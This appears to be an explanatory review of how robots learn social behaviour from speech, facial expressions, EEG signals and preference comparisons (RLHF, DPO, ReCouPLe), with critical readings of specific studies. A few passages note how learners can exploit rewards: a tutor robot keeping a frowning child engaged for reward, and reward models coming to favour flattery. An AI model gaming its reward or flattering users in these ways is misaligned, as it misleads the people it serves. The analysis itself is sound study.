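Tarakli tested the system with 12 adults, who taught Vector, a small commercial robot on wheels, to fetch a cube and put it down in the right place on a grid of 25 squares. Each person taught it once by speaking and once by pressing "correct" or "incorrect" on a tablet after each action, and the order of the two methods varied. Vector had eight attempts of up to 15 steps with each method.

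The robot approached expert performance within the first few attempts when people taught it with speech, but it improved more slowly with the buttons and had a much lower success rate. Tarakli reports that the difference was over 70% and highly significant. When people could speak, they gave more feedback at first, but less as the robot improved. They mostly used evaluation and guidance, with fewer corrections.

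However, these scores come from the training itself, when people could tell the robot where to go next. A robot that only obeyed instructions would also have scored well. Tarakli would have needed to let the robot perform alone afterwards to find out how much it had learned. People could also give three kinds of feedback when they spoke but only one on the tablet, so the comparison cannot show whether speaking is better than pressing buttons. Adding a few arrow buttons to the tablet might have produced some of the same benefit.

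The language model's interpretations were about equally accurate when Tarakli removed the examples from its instructions, reworded the instructions, or translated the remarks into Arabic, French, Spanish and Italian. This test used only 20 remarks, all from people teaching the same simple task.

Tarakli developed ECLAIR with children in mind, but has not yet tested it with them. In an earlier study in the thesis, primary school children taught a robot in their classrooms by evaluating its answers. They were more engaged when teaching the robot than when practising alone, and in some cases remembered more of the material. Children who knew less at the start benefited more. These results concern the children's learning, not the robot's, and the lessons covered schoolwork rather than social behaviour.

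Another study in the thesis examined whether teaching a robot makes people trust it more. Its 143 participants were involved to different degrees in teaching a robot about shapes. Those most involved felt they had invested more in the robot, but they did not trust it significantly more than the others did. This is mildly reassuring, since teaching a robot social behaviour gives its owner no reason to trust its advice on other subjects.

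### Combining a sentence with a push

A push shows the robot a better movement but not the reason for it. If an owner pushes a cup away from her face and happens to lower it, the robot can't tell from the push alone whether she wanted the cup farther away or lower. A spoken remark can supply the reason. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines pushes and remarks to work out which preference a person meant to express.

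Like the robot with the cup, QuickLAP describes behaviour with features and gives each one a weight. After a push, the program sends the person's remark to a language model, together with the way the push changed the features and a description of the surroundings. The model first marks which features the remark is about. In a second step, it suggests how much their weights should change and how confident it is. We can write the update for each weight as

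change = w × (change suggested by the words) + (1 − w) × v × (change in the feature after the push)

where w = v / (v + s). Here v is how freely the weight may change. It is large for features that the remark is about and very small for the others. The uncertainty of the language model's suggestion is s. The more confident the model is, the smaller s becomes, and the more the words count relative to the push.

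Suppose a woman pushes a delivery robot away from a man standing beside a vase. The robot ends up 0.4 metres further from both and 0.4 metres closer to a wall. From the push alone, the robot learns to keep away from men and vases and to move closer to walls.

If she also says "not so close", the language model can rule out the wall, but she could mean the man or the vase. The model marks both and suggests a change of 0.3 for each with low confidence. If she says "not so close to him", it marks only the man and suggests a change of 0.9 with high confidence. Let v be 1 for marked features and 0.01 for the others, and let s be 4 for the vague remark and 0.25 for the clear one. For the marked features, the words then have a weight w of 0.2 if the remark is vague and 0.8 if it is clear, and the robot changes its preferences as follows.

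| Preference for distance from | Push only | Push and "not so close" | Push and "not so close to him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | +0.40 | +0.38 | +0.80 |
| The vase | +0.40 | +0.38 | 0.00 |
| The wall | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The vague remark still helps, because the robot no longer learns to stay close to the wall. To tell whether the man or the vase mattered, it needs a clearer sentence or another correction where only one of them is present.

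In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, QuickLAP's error in estimating the person's preferences was 0.08, compared with 0.59 when learning from pushes alone. The improvement was smaller for a simulated robot arm, where the error fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This is a reduction of about 56%, compared with the figure of over 70% in the paper's abstract for the two simulators. A version that updated its estimates from the language model's suggestions alone did about as well as the full system. However, the simulated remarks were mostly direct requests to avoid something, and the language model also received information about what each push had changed.

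Abi Nader and colleagues asked 15 non-experts to teach a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. QuickLAP learned their preferences with significantly less error than either pushes or language alone, and people ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The push mattered more with real people than in the simulations, partly because people said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any of the features. The language model was then less confident, so the program relied more on the steering.

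The participants first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, so there was a right answer to compare with the robot's estimate. Testing the system on personal distance would be harder, because the owner's preference may be vague.

### What words leave unclear

Language can resolve some of the ambiguity in a push or a button press, but it also creates new ambiguities. If the robot drops a tray and its owner says "Oh, brilliant" in a flat voice, a transcript contains only praise. ECLAIR could reward the robot for dropping the tray, because its language model receives only text. Kismet's program might have detected the tone, but it could not have interpreted a correction. A robot that used both words and tone could treat a mismatch between them as a sign of sarcasm, though it would also have to recognise friendly teasing.

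Politeness makes disapproval sound weaker. "That was lovely, but maybe a little further away next time" may be a serious complaint from someone who feels uncomfortable. A program that records the first half as a reward of 1 will strengthen the behaviour the speaker wants the robot to change. Giving guidance priority over praise in the same sentence would be safer, but the program would then never record praise from people who add a suggestion out of habit.

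Vague praise is no clearer than a button press. "Good" does not specify whether the owner liked the robot's joke, its timing or the silence afterwards. Even a precise remark can be matched to the wrong action. ECLAIR gives its language model only the robot's last action, so if the owner says "I liked it when you waved earlier", the program has no record of the wave and may reward the last action instead.

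Delays make learning from speech harder in fast interactions. In the QuickLAP studies, recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took about three to six seconds. The program can store when a person spoke and later match the remark to the right movement, but meanwhile the robot may continue the behaviour the person objected to. Breazeal and Aryananda thought people would tolerate a delay of only about a second.

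Speech recognition can also change a word. One participant in the QuickLAP study mispronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin. Another said "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it, and the combination of words and steering prevented the program from learning the wrong preference. These examples are encouraging, but Abi Nader and colleagues did not measure how often the system resolves such contradictions. The surroundings would help less if the program mistook "don't come in" for "do come in", since both make sense at a door.

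The same ability to fill in a missing meaning can lead a language model to infer an intention the speaker did not have. An owner who says "it's noisy in here" may be complaining about the neighbours. If the model takes this as a request for silence, the robot might stop greeting her, and a stored note could keep it silent for weeks. QuickLAP is meant to limit such mistakes by giving uncertain interpretations less weight, but this works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that it roughly does, and describe calibrating that confidence as an open problem.

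A robot that can talk can also ask "Do you want me to be quieter?" before it changes anything. Answering takes its owner a few seconds, and she will soon tire of it if the robot asks after every remark. Asking makes most sense when the possible meanings of a remark would lead to very different behaviour, or when the robot is about to store a lasting rule.

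## Learning from faces, laughter and other signs of emotion

A robot may be able to tell from its owner's laughter that she liked its joke, without interrupting her to ask. Implicit feedback such as laughter may also continue after she has tired of pressing buttons, but it has no agreed meaning. The designer gives a press on "good" a value of 1, whereas the robot has to estimate what a smile is worth.

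### From a sensor to a change in behaviour

When the robot tells its joke, a camera records perhaps 30 images per second. One program finds the owner's face in each image and measures its movements, such as how far the corners of her mouth have risen. Another program, trained on labelled examples, uses these measurements to estimate, for instance, an 80% chance that she is smiling. A formula combines the estimates from several seconds into one reward, which the learning rule uses to change the value of telling that joke. The process can instead start from the pitch and energy of sound recorded by a microphone, or from scalp voltages recorded by electrodes, and the later steps are the same.

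Each step can introduce errors. The sensor may record nothing useful. If the program needs to see a face, a child who turns away from a dull lesson produces no reading instead of a low one. Some expressions last less than half a second, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that programs trained on acted expressions may miss them. The program can also mistake one expression for another, such as a squint for a smile. Even if it correctly identifies a smile, the owner may be smiling at a message on her phone rather than at the robot.

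The designer has to decide which seconds of the owner's expression to count and how to score them. If the reward is the average strength of the owner's smile, a cheerful owner will seem to approve of everything. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess robot for children whose reward was instead the change in the child's *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant the child's emotion seemed) from before the robot's action to after it. The learning rule may also credit the reward to the wrong action.

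These errors compound. Suppose 80% of the smiles a program reports are real, 80% of the real ones are reactions to the robot's last action, and 80% of those reactions express approval. Then only about half of the reported smiles (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) express approval of the last action.

### A robot that learned which jokes got a laugh

In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (2018), Weber, Ritschel and colleagues tried to teach a robot what its listener found funny. The robot, Reeti, could tell three types of joke, pull faces, make sounds or combine these. It had 108 jokes, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, but it learned only which category worked best and then picked an example from it at random, so it would not keep repeating a successful joke.

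A webcam and a headset microphone supplied the signals. One program estimated the probability that the listener was smiling and another the probability that they were laughing, and the reward was

reward = ½ × average smile + ½ × average laughter

The averages covered the time from the punchline to the end of the action. For example, averages of 0.6 for smiling and 0.8 for laughter gave a reward of 0.7. Weber and colleagues used each program's confidence as a measure of intensity, although confidence can be high even for a faint smile. They also excluded moments without laughter from the laughter average, so one brief laugh could score as highly as a long one.

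Twenty-four students each listened to two sessions of 25 actions. In one session, Reeti tried every category once and then usually chose the one with the highest estimated value. In the other, it chose at random. Half the students heard the learning session first.

Over both sessions, the robot's learning made no clear difference to how much people smiled and laughed. The order of the sessions seemed to matter, so Weber and colleagues compared the first sessions alone. The 12 people who started with the learning robot were significantly more amused than the 12 who started with the random one, a large difference of 0.87 standard deviations.

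Weber and colleagues concluded that first impressions last, because each group's amusement stayed at about the same level when the robot changed. But this would also have happened if the first group had more people who laugh easily, which is quite possible with groups of 12. The two groups had rated their own sense of humour about equally, but that does not show they laughed equally easily. The more direct test, which compared each person with themselves, found no benefit.

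The learning robot changed its behaviour, repeating its favourite categories much more often than the random robot did. But some listeners' ratings favoured the random robot, perhaps because its performance was more varied. Timing also caused problems, because some people needed a moment to understand a joke and laughed only when the next action had begun. This lowered the joke's reward and could raise the reward for the next action.

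### Why the reward formula matters for a tutor

Laughter is a reasonable measure of a comedian's success, but not necessarily of a tutor's, because a child can enjoy a lesson without learning much. Two studies with Tega, a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear, used different rewards for tutoring.

The first study, *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016), put Tega in three preschool classrooms for two months. Thirty-four children aged three to five played a Spanish vocabulary game on a tablet. A cartoon toucan taught the words, while Tega played alongside the child. After each task, Tega could do nothing or respond in one of six ways, such as cheering the child's effort, laughing, or yawning and saying it was tired.

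A smartphone app estimated the child's valence from −100 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 100, both from the child's face. The reward was

reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

A child with a neutral expression (valence 0) and an engagement of 50 produced a reward of 50. If the child frowned and valence fell to −40, the reward was still 42. Neither this formula nor Reeti's can produce a negative number, so a bad reaction only reduces the robot's reward. A robot that decides when to end a conversation could therefore collect more reward by keeping a frowning child there, much as the earlier robot circled the table for encouragement.

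Tega learned with SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the robot takes next, not the best available one. The program distinguished 24 situations, based on the child's valence and engagement, whether the child had just used the tablet, and whether the last answer was right. With seven possible responses to each situation, it had 168 values to learn. It started with a policy that mostly mirrored the child's mood, and it explored 75% of the time in the first session and 25% from the third session onwards.

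Valence rose between the first and last sessions among children whose robot adapted to them and fell among children whose robot kept the initial policy, a significant difference. The children also learned new Spanish words, but the main advantage Gordon and colleagues report for the adaptive robot was in mood. The reward did not include vocabulary, so it did not directly train Tega to help the children learn more words.

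Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach*, used a storytelling robot in schools for three months. The robot personalised the sequence of stories for each child. According to Akalin and Loutfi, its reward was a weighted sum of engagement and learning. Children with this robot learned and retained more of the target words, and used more of the target sentence structures, than children who had a fixed-curriculum robot or no robot.

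The studies also differed in length, activities and what the robot could change, so the new formula may not be the reason for this success. Tega chose its emotional responses in the first study and the teaching material in the second. Neither experiment compared two reward formulas on the same robot.

A simple example shows how the formula could matter. Suppose a tutor can either do a silly dance or ask the child to retell a story using a new word. On scales from 0 to 100, the dance scores 80 for enjoyment and 20 for learning, while retelling the story scores 50 and 70. If enjoyment has a weight of w and learning has a weight of 1 − w, the rewards are

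dance: 80w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 60w

retelling: 50w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 20w

The two are equal when w is 0.625. The robot will ask for the story if w is lower and dance if it is higher. A reward that measures only the child's emotions sets w to 1, so the robot will always dance.

The weight at which the robot's choice flips also depends on the units. If the designer records learning out of 10 instead of 100, the scores of 20 and 70 become 2 and 7, and the choice flips at a weight of only 0.14. If the designer then sets both weights to 0.5, intending to treat enjoyment and learning equally, the robot will choose to dance.

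Sensor errors can change the choice as well. At a weight of 0.6 on the original scales, the robot asks for the story, but it will dance instead if the camera overestimates enjoyment of the dance by 10 points. Learning is also harder to measure than enjoyment, because a smile appears at once, while checking whether the child remembers the word may require a vocabulary test the next day.

### Reading a customer's face

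Facial feedback may suit a robot waiter because part of a waiter's job is to make customers comfortable. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* describes a robot that learned how to approach customers and where to stand. The researchers first trained it on examples that online workers had labelled for appropriateness. They then let one version adapt to customers' facial expressions and another to their spoken responses.

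Twenty-one people tried the versions. They rated both adaptive robots as more enjoyable and sociable than the robot with only the initial training and a robot that behaved at random. They also found the adaptive robots' positions more appropriate. These results support adapting to the customer, but they do not show that a robot learns better from faces than from words. People may also like a robot that visibly responds to them, even if it learns little from their reactions. The researchers could test this with a robot that adapted to recordings of another customer's face.

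Initial training helps because one customer supplies only a few reactions, and a robot with more possible actions needs more of them. Haru, an experimental tabletop robot, has over 100 expressive routines. A robot like it would need over 100 reactions to get just one for each routine. *Developing Autonomous Robot-Mediated Behavior Coaching Sessions with Haru* (2024) describes sessions in which Haru instead followed a dialogue structure that the designers had loaded into its control program.

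### How well faces predict a person's judgement

To find out how much a robot can learn from a face, researchers need another record of what the person thought. Li and colleagues used button presses for this. They asked 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train a video-game character with TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's approval. Each person had up to 15 minutes and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval while a camera filmed their face. The analysis covers 498 of the participants.

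Li and colleagues told some trainers that their facial expressions would also teach the character, although it learned only from their key presses. Some trainers saw a leaderboard that compared them with family members or friends training alongside them. Afterwards, a neural network used two seconds of video around each key press to predict whether the press was positive or negative. It made these predictions for people whose faces it had not seen in training.

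| Accuracy of predictions from faces | Without leaderboard | With leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Not told to use their faces | 66% | 73% |
| Told to use their faces | 70% | 78% |

Random guesses were right about half the time. Telling people to use their faces raised accuracy by four or five percentage points, and the leaderboard raised it by seven or eight. Both made people's faces more expressive. But someone who makes a happy face to teach is giving explicit feedback, so the 66% is the fairest guide to what a robot can learn from spontaneous expressions.

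By the policy shaping formula, if a program reads approval correctly 78% of the time, an action with two more positive readings than negative ones has a 93% chance of being right. At 66% accuracy, the same probability requires four more positive readings than negative ones. These figures are too optimistic for a person who regularly smiles when annoyed.

Li and colleagues also tried training the character with these predictions instead of the recorded button presses. In three of the four groups, the character did only a little better than with random feedback. In the group with the most readable faces, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from the correct positive and negative labels. This was a simulation with recorded data, so nobody reacted to the character's new behaviour. The button presses also marked when people were evaluating the character, which a robot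 in a home would have to work out itself.

Cui and colleagues recorded the reactions of people who had no feedback buttons and had not been asked to teach. For their framework, EMPATHIC, 17 people watched a simulated taxi on a screen, and the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The viewers earned $6 for each passenger the taxi picked up, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. The taxi sometimes headed for the obstacles, which gave viewers plenty to react to. Because of the payments, the researchers could assume that viewers wanted the taxi to collect passengers, so they labelled the recordings of viewers' faces with the taxi's rewards.

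A neural network then learned to predict the rewards from the viewers' facial expressions and head movements. Cui and colleagues tested whether it correctly ranked the rewards for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. They used a score that is 1 for the correct order, 0 on average for random guesses and −1 for the reverse order. On new recordings of the same people, the network scored significantly better than chance, though its scores varied from person to person.

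Some faces were hard for people to read, too. Six of the researchers tried to work out the order by watching the viewers' reactions without knowing what the objects were. Their average scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only one did significantly better than chance after a correction for multiple tests. The network generally did poorly with the same viewers as the researchers did.

It was also hard to tell from a single gesture whether the taxi had hit a roadblock or a parked car, although one carried five times the penalty of the other. A social robot with the same problem might give equal weight to mild irritation and real distress. Reactions were also hard to match to events, because they tended to occur anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event, when people could see a crash coming, to 3.6 seconds after it. TAMER's usual delay calculation links feedback only to earlier events, so it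 would attribute an early grimace to something the taxi had already done.

In a small live test, the taxi learned from the faces of ten new people as they watched, and it did better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. Cui and colleagues also applied the network to recordings of 14 people watching a real robot arm sort cans for recycling. Averaged across viewers, the network's predictions ranked eight movements fairly well, with a score of 0.70. However, the arm only repeated preset movements, so this tested whether viewers' faces could be used to evaluate a robot, not whether the robot could learn from them.

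Most of the viewers were computer science students, who watched closely in a quiet room with money at stake. An owner who is cooking dinner may not look at the robot at all, and her expression may have nothing to do with what it is doing.

### Signals from the brain

When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called the *error-related potential*. It can also occur when they see a robot make a mistake, and scalp electrodes can record it through electroencephalography (EEG). Because the response is involuntary, people do not produce it to be polite, as they might a smile.

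Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this signal to train a robot arm to move a can without hitting the objects around it. A neural network examined two seconds of EEG and estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error. The reward from the brain signal was

reward = 1 − p

An estimated error probability of 90% gave a reward of 0.1, and one of 20% gave 0.8. The program combined this reward with other signals, such as a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions.

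The arm was simulated, and while it practised, the program replayed EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier study. The experiment therefore tested whether a robot could learn from a reward as unreliable as decoded EEG. It did not test whether a robot could learn from a person in real time, because the recordings could not react to what the arm did.

In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% when it used a detailed reward that the researchers had designed by hand. Kim and colleagues describe these results as comparable, although they differ by 15 percentage points and varied widely. With only the reward for success and the penalty for collisions, the arm never succeeded. The network classified most people's signals with 70% to 90% accuracy, but did barely better than chance for some. In a further test with three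 weights for the brain signal, the arm did best with the highest.

Moving a can is also a much clearer task than being good company. The recordings showed how people respond when a robot violates their expectations, but a good joke also violates expectations, so the program might classify surprise as disapproval. The formula also gives a delightful greeting the same reward as an unremarkable one if neither seems like an error. Few owners will want to wear an electrode cap at home.

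### When a smile is not approval

Cui and colleagues labelled the gestures of the people watching the taxi and found that frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones. Smiles were common but had no strong connection with either, although Reeti's reward formula counts them as positive. People may have smiled at a crash because it was funny, even though it cost them money.

Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. A guest might also smile politely while refusing a third drink from a robot waiter, or out of embarrassment when the robot announces her order to the whole room. If the robot treats both smiles as rewards, it will offer more drinks and make more announcements. Some psychologists see facial expressions as tools for influencing other people rather than displays of inner feelings. On this view, the meaning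 of an expression depends on who is present and what the person making it wants from them.

Context can resolve some of this ambiguity. A program that receives information about what the robot has just done can reasonably treat a smile as approval after a joke and ignore one after the robot drops a tray. But the designer then has to specify what smiles mean in each situation. Cui and colleagues gave their network no information about the task so that they could use it for both the taxi and the robot arm.

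The robot can also learn how a particular person reacts. Suppose an owner rates 20 jokes with buttons while a camera records her face. She smiles at nine of the ten she likes but also, out of politeness, at six of the ten she dislikes. If a new joke has an even chance of pleasing her, a smile raises that chance only to 60% (0.9 out of 0.9 + 0.6). A straight face lowers it to 20% (0.1 out of 0.1 + 0.4), so the robot can learn more from a missing smile than from a smile.

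Cui and colleagues expect that training the system for each user would improve its predictions, but they did not test this. Such training would also require some of the explicit feedback that facial expressions are supposed to replace, and the robot would need new ratings if the user's habits changed. Those habits might change because the user knows that the robot learns from her smiles. She may smile on purpose to encourage it, or keep a straight face so that it will stop telling jokes.

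## Learning from ratings and comparisons

If an owner's smiles are hard to interpret, she can instead judge the robot's behaviour afterwards. For instance, she might watch recordings of two greetings and choose the better one. Her choice applies to each greeting as a whole, so it doesn't matter that her response is delayed. Roboticists have borrowed this approach from the developers of language models, who use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

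### From a choice to a reward

A comparison gives the program an order but no number. To get from one to the other, RLHF uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone trained a robot with it. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that a reward model predicts for two behaviours, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where e is about 2.718. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Because the formula never reaches 100%, it allows for people who sometimes choose inconsistently.

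Suppose the reward model predicts 0.5 for a nod and 1.5 for a wave with both arms. The formula gives the owner a 27% chance of preferring the nod, but she prefers it. The program raises the reward for the nod and lowers the one for the wave, each by a step size multiplied by 0.73, the probability it had given to a preference for the wave. With a step size of 0.5, the nod rises to 0.87 and the wave falls to 1.13, which raises the predicted chance of her choosing the nod to 43%. If the model had given her choice a probability of 95%, each reward would have moved by only 0.025.

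A real reward model is usually a neural network, so the program changes the network's weights instead of two entries in a table. One comparison therefore also affects the predictions for similar greetings. As a result, the model can use a few hundred comparisons to make predictions about behaviour that nobody has compared, but a mistake in one comparison can also make other predictions worse.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a robot cannot learn from comparisons alone whether both greetings were poor.

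### Staying close to the starting policy

The next step is to change the robot's policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward. Without any restriction, the program would look for whatever the reward model scores most highly, including strange behaviour that people never saw and that the model overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

objective = average of [r(a) − β × log(π(a) / π₀(a))]

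Here π₀(a) is the probability that the starting policy chooses behaviour a, π(a) is the probability under the new policy, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

If a robot initially nods 20% of the time and waves 80%, and nodding earns one point more reward than waving, how often it nods after training depends heavily on β.

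| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the robot nods after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

A strong penalty for departing from the starting policy limits the damage from errors in the reward model, but it also preserves that policy's faults. If the starting policy never chooses a behaviour, the trained policy won't choose it either, however much people would like it.

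*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the last formula also works in reverse. If we know how much more often a policy chooses a behaviour than it did at the start, we can calculate the reward that would have produced the change. Putting this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

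P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β × log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

where σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + e^−x). With β at 1, a robot that has gone from nodding 20% of the time to 40%, and from waving 80% of the time to 60%, has an implied reward that is about one point higher for nodding. That corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the nod. DPO adjusts the policy directly until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

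Direct preference optimisation (DPO) saves a good deal of computing and trial and error. However, it usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so researchers have to ask people again to judge the new behaviour.

### Five rounds of gestures for Pepper

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from comparisons between short clips. Researchers can now also tune a language model, much as they would a chatbot, to write the code that moves a robot. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) did this for the gestures that the humanoid robot Pepper makes while it talks.

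GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, wrote each gesture as a series of commands. Each command moved one joint to a set angle and speed, and was followed by a pause. The model also wrote 50 phrases for Pepper to say, ten each for greeting, encouraging, apologising, explaining and collaborating. The phrases stayed the same for five rounds, so only the gestures changed.

A total of 250 people watched videos of Pepper online, with 50 new participants in each round. Each person rated 20 gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add comments. This produced 1,000 evaluations a round, or 20 for each gesture.

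Lee and colleagues averaged each gesture's ratings and built comparisons from the averages, so nobody compared two gestures directly. They made 1,350 comparisons between gestures in the same category and another 150 between gestures from different rounds. A greeting with an average of 3.1 for fluidity would rank above one with 2.9, and the comparison would look the same if the averages were 4.5 and 1.5. Averages also hide disagreement. If half the participants give a gesture 5 and the other half give it 1, it ranks below one that everybody rates 3.1.

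After each of the first four rounds, Lee and colleagues used DPO to tune the language model on the comparisons. Each time, they also had a language model summarise the comments, and added the summary and the average ratings to the conversation history in the prompt, next to the phrase and the code for the gesture. By the last round, the model had learned from 4,000 evaluations.

The gestures in the fifth round scored significantly higher than those in the first on all three ratings in all five categories. Apologies improved most overall, and greetings and encouragement also improved substantially. Gestures for explaining and collaborating took longer to improve, perhaps because it is less obvious what they should look like. Relevance and fluidity rose more than expressiveness. Average relevance for encouragement rose from 2.00 to 2.78, while the largest gain in expressiveness was 0.32, for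 apologies.

These gains started from a low point, and a relevance of 2.78 is still below the middle of the scale. Only about half of the evaluations in the last round were above 3. The participants judged short videos, so the study does not show whether people who talk to Pepper in person would notice the improvement.

### How the robot lost its variety

The ratings rose most sharply in the second round, then partly fell back before recovering. The gestures also changed. In the first round, Pepper mostly raised its arms and opened its hands. Some participants criticised the arm movements in their comments, and in the second round the model largely stopped using the arms. By the third, it often used a nod instead of a whole-body gesture. The fourth round brought slower arm movements and a new forward bow for apologies. In the fifth, the gestures became less varied as the model reused movements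 from earlier rounds.

This caution came partly from the participants, who preferred a few smooth movements to many jerky ones and objected less to gestures that did too little than to gestures that did too much. Pepper's built-in speech software also made it hard to time gestures to the words, which further favoured simple gestures. A model that learns from such ratings can improve its score by leaving movements out.

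To separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback, Lee and colleagues tested the tuned model without the conversation history and the original model with it. Without the history, the tuned model used the same four or five gestures for everything from greetings to explanations. The original model with the history produced gestures similar to those of the full system, and occasionally new ones, but they were less fluid.

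Feedback in the prompt therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and it required no training. DPO's contribution was clearest in relevance and fluidity. The two effects are not fully separated, because DPO-tuned models wrote much of the gesture code in the history. The original model may have benefited indirectly from the tuning when it received that history.

The formula for the penalised policy shows how preference training can reduce variety. If a robot uses ten gestures equally often and one has a predicted reward 0.3 higher than the rest, training with β at 0.1 raises that gesture's share from 10% to 69%. The other nine may be nearly as good, but the robot will rarely use them. Rating gestures one at a time does not correct this, because the twentieth identical nod gets the same reward as the first. A robot's owner would probably mind the repetition more than a study participant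 who watches only 20 videos.

Designers could reward variety separately, or ask people to compare whole conversations in which repetition is visible. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the model building blocks larger than single joints, and software that moves the robot smoothly between poses.

### When the preferred behaviours share an irrelevant trait

A reward model can predict every choice correctly and still learn the wrong thing. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, and she always prefers the movement towards the large box.

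A model that gives two points for a large box and nothing for colour predicts each choice with a probability of 88%, as does a model that gives two points for a red box and nothing for size. More comparisons of the same kind cannot show which model is correct. If the robot later chooses between a large blue box and a small red one, it will pick the small one if it uses the second model.

In social behaviour, many features occur together by coincidence, so a reward model can learn to reward the wrong one. If the greetings an owner prefers were all recorded in the evening, when the robot spoke quietly, the model may learn to reward a quiet voice, even if she liked them because the robot kept its distance. The same problem can make a reward model favour flattery if the answers people prefer also happen to agree with them.

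One remedy is to collect comparisons in which the traits vary independently, for example by including some with a large blue box, but the designer first has to think of the trait. The other is to ask people to explain their choices.

### Asking for reasons

Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe, a method that learns from a person's choice and a short reason for it, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers that the reward model uses to describe behaviour. The program then splits the description of each behaviour into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. The reward model learns to predict the person's choice from the first part. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must also give both behaviours the same score. In the example with the boxes, the reward model would then have to predict the choice from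 size, without using colour.

They tested this in simulation with cubes instead of boxes. The reward model learned several tasks at once, and the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models that used camera images still preferred the right movement when the task was to pick up the larger cube. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

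| What the reward model learned from | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 17% | 53% |
| Comparisons, with reasons as an additional training signal | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 71% | 96% |

The 17% is worse than guessing, so the model had mostly learned colour. The table also shows that more varied tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube did not have the same colour in all of them. Reasons did not help everywhere. In one of the tests that used object positions instead of images, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than comparisons alone when the robot had to pull the cube.

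People would not have to explain every choice. In another test without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54% to 78%. Rewording the reasons in 16 ways did not lower accuracy.

The less strict version of ReCouPLe lets the remainder differ between the two behaviours, as long as the stated reason accounts for more of the preference. It did better in a test with several reasons and background colour as the misleading trait. Its looser assumption is closer to social behaviour, where someone may like a greeting for its timing and tone but mention only one.

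These tests involved no physical robot, and a program generated all the choices and reasons. The reasons were relevant by design, whereas people may not know why they preferred one greeting, or may give a polite reason instead of the real one. A reason such as "it seemed friendlier" would also be harder to link to a movement than "the cube is larger". Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

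In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people made 350 comparisons between routes of a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons but, unlike ReCouPLe, did not have to base its reward on the reasons.

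Nayak and colleagues also tried *regularisation*, which here means discouraging the model from predicting very large rewards or rewards that jump from one moment to the next. This helps because a comparison covers a whole route and doesn't show which moments led to the preference. They trained driving policies with the resulting rewards, and three judges chose between pairs of routes without knowing which policy had produced each one. The results below are for the higher of two weights given to the learned reward.

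| Training of the reward model | Reached the goal safely | Judges' preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Choices and regularisation | 82% | 82% |
| All three | 73% | 80% |

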